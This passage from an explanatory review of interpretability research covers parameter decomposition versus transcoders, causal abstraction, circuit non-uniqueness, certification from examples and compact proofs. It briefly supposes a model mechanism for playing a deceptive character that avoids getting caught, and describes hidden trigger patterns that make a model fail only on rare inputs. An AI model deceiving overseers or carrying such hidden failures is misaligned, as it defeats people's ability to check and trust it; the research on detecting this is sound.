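The paper also compares the edit with LoRA updates trained to do the same thing. An update trained on 947 examples was better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near emoticons and elsewhere. One trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it. The test therefore shows that a clean edit is possible in a favourable case, which is useful when there are few examples to train on, but not how often a behaviour has a subcomponent of its own.

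### Parts of the model or an imitation of it?

The main alternative to parameter decomposition for MLPs is the transcoder, a separately trained layer that imitates an MLP using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Some transcoders replace one layer each, and others write to several layers. When each transcoder was trained in the usual way, to reproduce its own layer's output, parameter decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting those parts.

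But this comparison favoured parameter decomposition, because only that method was trained on the model's final predictions. The advantage disappeared once the researchers trained transcoders on them too. The next table shows how much the loss rose when they replaced all four MLPs. A replacement layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier replacements.

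| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders outperform subcomponents in the conditions they were trained for but fail badly in others. They seem to learn to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. Subcomponents can't differ as much from the original model, because any selection of them is still a set of weights for the same architecture. A well-trained transcoder may be good enough for predicting what the model does, but stability across conditions matters more than the best score for understanding how the weights do it.

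In another test, a language model had to pick the one passage out of five on which a given unit wasn't active. The subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder units and better than units trained on the final predictions, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

Transcoders also tend to split features, replacing one general unit with several narrow ones when given more units. By contrast, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above) even when the researchers made eight times as many available. This agrees with the 2 × 2 example, where extra narrow parts ruined the output when they were on together.

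### Would a second run find the same parts?

If a model has one true set of mechanisms, repeated decompositions should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposition with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents and 1 for identical ones. Comparing only the columns gave 0.48. The corresponding figures for transcoders were 0.81 and 0.61 with the usual training, and 0.44 and 0.35 when trained on the final predictions.

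A second run finds related parts, but mostly not the same ones. The researchers suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. That is reasonable if one wants a usable account of the model, but the disagreement makes it hard to call any particular subcomponent *the* mechanism for a job. It also weakens one of their results on splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 57% for transcoders, but the 2.7% would be low anyway if most subcomponents had no close match at all.

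The 2 × 2 matrix shows how such ties can arise. For the input (2, 1), all four rows in the table give a nonzero number, so the splits A + B and C + D both need two parts. If every input were like this, none of the five terms would favour one split over the other.

### What if most of the model is always active?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected more generally that the method seems to depend on each part mattering at only a few tokens, whereas the most important mechanisms may be useful at many. The reader's example was the mechanism that would lead a model to play a deceptive character who tries not to get caught. A model might need it once in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, but much more often after further training. The reader also doubted that transformers are very sparse in general, though the world they describe might be.

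One of the researchers replied that the method can find parts that are nearly always active, as it did with the pair that attends to recent tokens. He accepted that it would have trouble separating many mechanisms in the same layer if all of them were active at every position. If each is sometimes inactive, separating them lowers the training loss, so in principle the method should be able to do it. He didn't know how well it would work in practice on mechanisms that are active much of the time.

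Decomposition can also miss very rare mechanisms. Each training step uses about 33,000 tokens, so a mechanism the model needs once in ten million tokens appears in about one step in 300 and has almost no effect on the average loss. Its average importance would also be below one in a million, so the researchers wouldn't count it among the parts in use. They suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of text instead, which would take less compute and could include many more examples of a rare behaviour.

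The same group expects to move to larger models, and Goodfire says the method will probably need more changes to work on them. The group also proposes decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They suggest expressing the change from a single training step in terms of the existing subcomponents, to see which ones it strengthens or weakens and whether it adds anything new.

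## Can an account of the parameters be matched to an account of the behaviour?

Ablation, sparse training and parameter decomposition all produce descriptions that are shorter than a list of weights and more informative than a list of outputs. To call such a description correct, we need to know what it means to match both the parameters and the behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that we know every low-level cause of a model's output, because we have its weights and its arithmetic, but this doesn't help anyone understand why it answers as it does.

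### Knowing every transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers fully understand. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors running three video games and removed the transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game. Each transistor does a tiny general job, such as helping to store a bit, and removing it stops any game that needs that job. A researcher who didn't know this might have concluded that some transistors were specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Although Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip, their analyses didn't reveal how it works.

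In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system like this. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, which for the five-parameter adder is addition. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, here working through the columns with a carry. The implementation level covers the parts that perform those steps, here two attention heads and five numbers. A list of parameters belongs to the implementation level and a table of outputs to the computational level, so the puzzle leaves out the algorithm that connects them.

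Too much detail can make an explanation misleading. Geiger and colleagues repeat a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, the target's crimson colour did cause the peck, but saying so suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. An explanation that cites 432 exact weights is misleading in the same way, because many other lists of weights, including those of every rescaled version of the network, would have given the same answer.

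### Two ways to add on a clock face

We could skip the algorithmic level if a model's behaviour determined its algorithm. Researchers have tested this on networks that learn modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually placed the numbers at equal angles around a circle, and the paper describes two algorithms that use such a circle.

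The Clock algorithm adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, the position of 1. To add angles using their coordinates, a network has to multiply the coordinates, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is also at 15°, at a distance of 0.71, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. This requires absolute values, which ReLU can easily provide, but no multiplication. It fails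 for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet.

With ω as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(ω(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Only the Pizza score depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network that had to give equal attention to both numbers, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they kept one circle at a time in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of sums right with only its main circle and 91% with three, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

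Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, they examined published networks of both kinds from the 2023 study. They grouped the MLP neurons by circle and looked at the inputs to each group. In both kinds of network, these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding the two points, as in the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. In networks of another design, which receive the two numbers side by side, the inputs formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The researchers still put all these networks in one family, because the disc is a projection of the torus.

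*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared algorithm, described at a higher level. In this account, both kinds of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders, although their neurons differ in detail. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail we include in an algorithm.

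### 45,543 readings of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation passes if we fix the network, the behaviour and the tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs, *a* and *b*. This can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", which have different intermediate steps.

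The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them gave all the right answers on their own. Méloux and colleagues then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. When they instead searched the network for two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle.

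These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a working circuit with a harmless connection added counts as a new circuit. The circuits also only had to work in isolation and on familiar inputs, and misleading circuits have passed such tests in weight-sparse models too. Stricter tests would rule out many of the 45,543 readings, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one. Choosing the simplest reading doesn't settle the matter either, because Méloux and colleagues found that several could be equally simple.

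### Matching an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another. It requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes inside the network as well as its normal outputs. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if there is:

- a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm, with any remaining neurons ignored
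- a translation from each group's activations to values of its variable
- agreement under intervention, so that changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

If *i* is a change to the network, τ translates states and ω translates changes, the last condition is:

τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*)

Researchers usually test for a match with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, record the activations of a group of neurons, and paste them into a run on another input. The proposed algorithm predicts the resulting output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which this prediction is right.

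One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*, with three neurons:

*P* = ReLU(*x* − *y*), *Q* = ReLU(*y* − *x*), *R* = ReLU(*x* + *y*)

output = (*P* + *Q* + *R*)/2

For inputs 1 and 2, the neurons hold 0, 1 and 3, so the output is 2. Two explanations predict the right output for every input. In the first, *P* and *Q* record which number is larger, and the network outputs that number. In the second, *P* and *Q* together hold the gap between the numbers, and the network adds this gap to the sum of the two numbers and halves the result.

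A swap can tell them apart. For 9 and 4, *P* and *Q* are 5 and 0. Suppose we paste these values into the run on 1 and 2. By the first explanation, the network should now treat the first number as the larger one and output 1. By the second, the gap is now 5, so the output should be (5 + 3)/2 = 4. The network outputs 4, so the first explanation is wrong. (Geiger and colleagues present the first explanation as an abstraction of this network, which the swap seems to rule out.)

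With large models, researchers accept a partial match between the two accounts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their goal as approximate causal abstraction, in which the share of successful swaps measures how close the match is.

### When the translation does the work

A good score on this test means little if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Features are often spread over many neurons, so researchers usually let the translation mix a layer's neurons before dividing them into groups. Most use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, and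 another is that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

The problem comes from the first assumption. If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations contain all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from them even if the network never does.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even though the models had learned nothing. As the models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A match with a simple map is therefore better evidence that the network uses the algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide when a map is too complex.

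Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches but could miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. It also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, even though each variable corresponded to a group of whole neurons.

### Could enough tests replace an explanation?

If we care only about behaviour, we might ignore the mechanism and test the model on many inputs. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many tests it would take to be certain that a model is right on every input. They call a set of inputs with their right answers a certificate for a class of models if any model in the class that gets them all right also gets every other input right. If the class contains only a model that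 always answers yes and one that always answers no, a single example is enough.

Their theorem for transformers assumes that:

- the inputs are strings of *n* bits and the output is yes or no
- every position can attend to every other, and attention takes a plain average over the highest-scoring positions, instead of the smooth weighting in most real models
- the weights have a fixed, limited precision, above some constant minimum
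- the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and knows only that the model belongs to the class.

Suppose a transformer architecture is enlarged by one attention head in the last layer and six numbers in each position's vector. Certifying any function that the original architecture can compute, within the enlarged class, then requires all 2^*n* possible inputs as examples.

The proof considers models in which the extra head recognises one pattern of bits and forces a fixed answer whenever that pattern appears. For every pattern, there is such a model that is wrong only on that pattern. Each test can expose only one of these models, so ruling them all out takes 1,048,576 tests for 20 bits, one for each pattern.

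If the number of parameters grows no faster than a power of *n*, and the precision no faster than the logarithm of *n*, some functions in the smaller class have certificates that also grow only as a power of *n*. These functions were not hard to certify from the start, so the extra head causes the difficulty. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If the circuits have a constant depth of at least two, one extra gate is enough to cause the difficulty.

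The theorem covers every model the architecture could express, however unlikely training is to produce it. It also concerns perfect or nearly perfect correctness. Showing that a model is wrong on no more than 1% of inputs doesn't require exponentially many examples. But a model that is wrong on 1% of 100-bit inputs is still wrong on about 10^28 of them.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for rare errors in models that nobody had sabotaged. They trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was right. All the models passed two checks of up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each without a mistake. The researchers then tested the models on the quarter of all possible pairs that they had held back.

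| Length of each number | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 | 15.5 |

The 10-bit models were tested on about 3.1 million cases, and no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same case. Ten well-chosen cases would have exposed all ten, but a random sample would need 3,010,601 cases, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so.

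### What a proof from the weights can settle

Someone who has a model's weights can do more than test its outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the weights of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy for them. The models were trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

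The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so 63 gets about 41 times as much as 60.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote a program that reads a model's weights and calculates an accuracy the model can't fall below. They also proved that the program's answer is valid for any weights. They estimated the length of each proof from how much computation the program needs.

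| Proof | Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separate attention from copying, then check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also use the explanation of how attention and copying work | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. Among the shorter proofs, those that used a more faithful explanation generally guaranteed a higher accuracy.

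The shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because the explanation leaves small errors unexplained. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the matrix that sets attention, so it describes that matrix almost completely. In practice, the remaining errors mostly cancel or don't matter, but a proof that doesn't describe them must allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model and bounded the errors crudely, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, although the models were as accurate as before. ARC's mechanistic estimates don't have to allow for the worst case, because they are meant to approximate the true accuracy without guaranteeing a minimum.

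*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. It lists two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. These proofs need an exact definition of the right answer for every input. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest number but not when it is to write a helpful reply, so the method can't yet guarantee most of what people want from a language model.

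### From one token to a whole text

Most of the evidence about language models in this field concerns the next token, but people who use a model usually care about whole texts. These texts also depend on the prompt, how a program chooses each token from the model's probabilities, and how long they are.

The same parameters can produce different behaviour, depending on how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 98% and a wrong one 2%. A program that always takes the most likely token will never choose the wrong one, while a program that picks tokens according to their probabilities will choose it once in 50 times. Many programs also have a temperature setting. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds in favour of the right token, from 49:1 to 2,401:1, so the wrong token comes up about once in 2,400 times.

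Small error rates also add up over a long text. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 37% of 1,000-token texts (0.999^1,000) will have no errors. The share is about 90% for 100-token texts and less than 1% for 5,000-token texts. For 90% of 1,000-token texts to have no errors, the error rate would have to be about 0.01% per token.

Suppose an explanation of a model predicts the model's chosen token 99.9% of the time. If its misses are independent, it will be wrong at least once in 63% of 1,000-token texts. If we used the explanation to write a text, the first miss would change the text that later predictions are based on, so the result could end up very different from the model's.

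Real errors are rarely independent, because a model's output becomes part of its input and one mistake can lead to others. Suppose errors come in runs of ten and the average error rate is 0.1% per token. A run then starts about once in 10,000 tokens, and about 90% of 1,000-token texts contain no errors. A few kinds of prompt may also produce most of the errors. We therefore can't predict from the average error rate alone how many texts will be good, or which ones.

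### Understanding the whole model, or enough of it

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now prefer to start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and measure their progress on test tasks. On this view, a partial explanation is a success if it helps solve the problem.

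This approach makes it less important whether an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that if the goal is to predict or control a model, several incompatible explanations can all be good enough. They cite a dispute in which critics warned that a popular method could work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders replied that the method still let people predict and change what the model did, which can be true even if the critics are right. Similarly, researchers suppressed harmful answers without knowing how the weights behind those answers produce them.

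ARC wants to understand models fully, and argues that researchers who share this goal have spent too little time fully understanding slightly complex models compared with partially understanding very complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. If researchers can't fully explain a few hundred parameters that do such a task, they are unlikely to fully explain billions that do it along with many other tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues also try to cover as much of a model as they can. Their adversarial tests support this approach by showing that parts that seem irrelevant to a prediction can still destroy it.

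The two sides are closer than this suggests, since ARC thinks that even partial success at estimating the probability of rare failures could be useful. They disagree mainly about whether tests will reveal the failures that matter. If tests do, usefulness on test tasks is a good guide, and a complete explanation may not be worth the effort. If a model could fail badly on inputs that nobody would think to try, good results on test tasks are weak evidence about those failures, and researchers would have to find them by reasoning from the weights.
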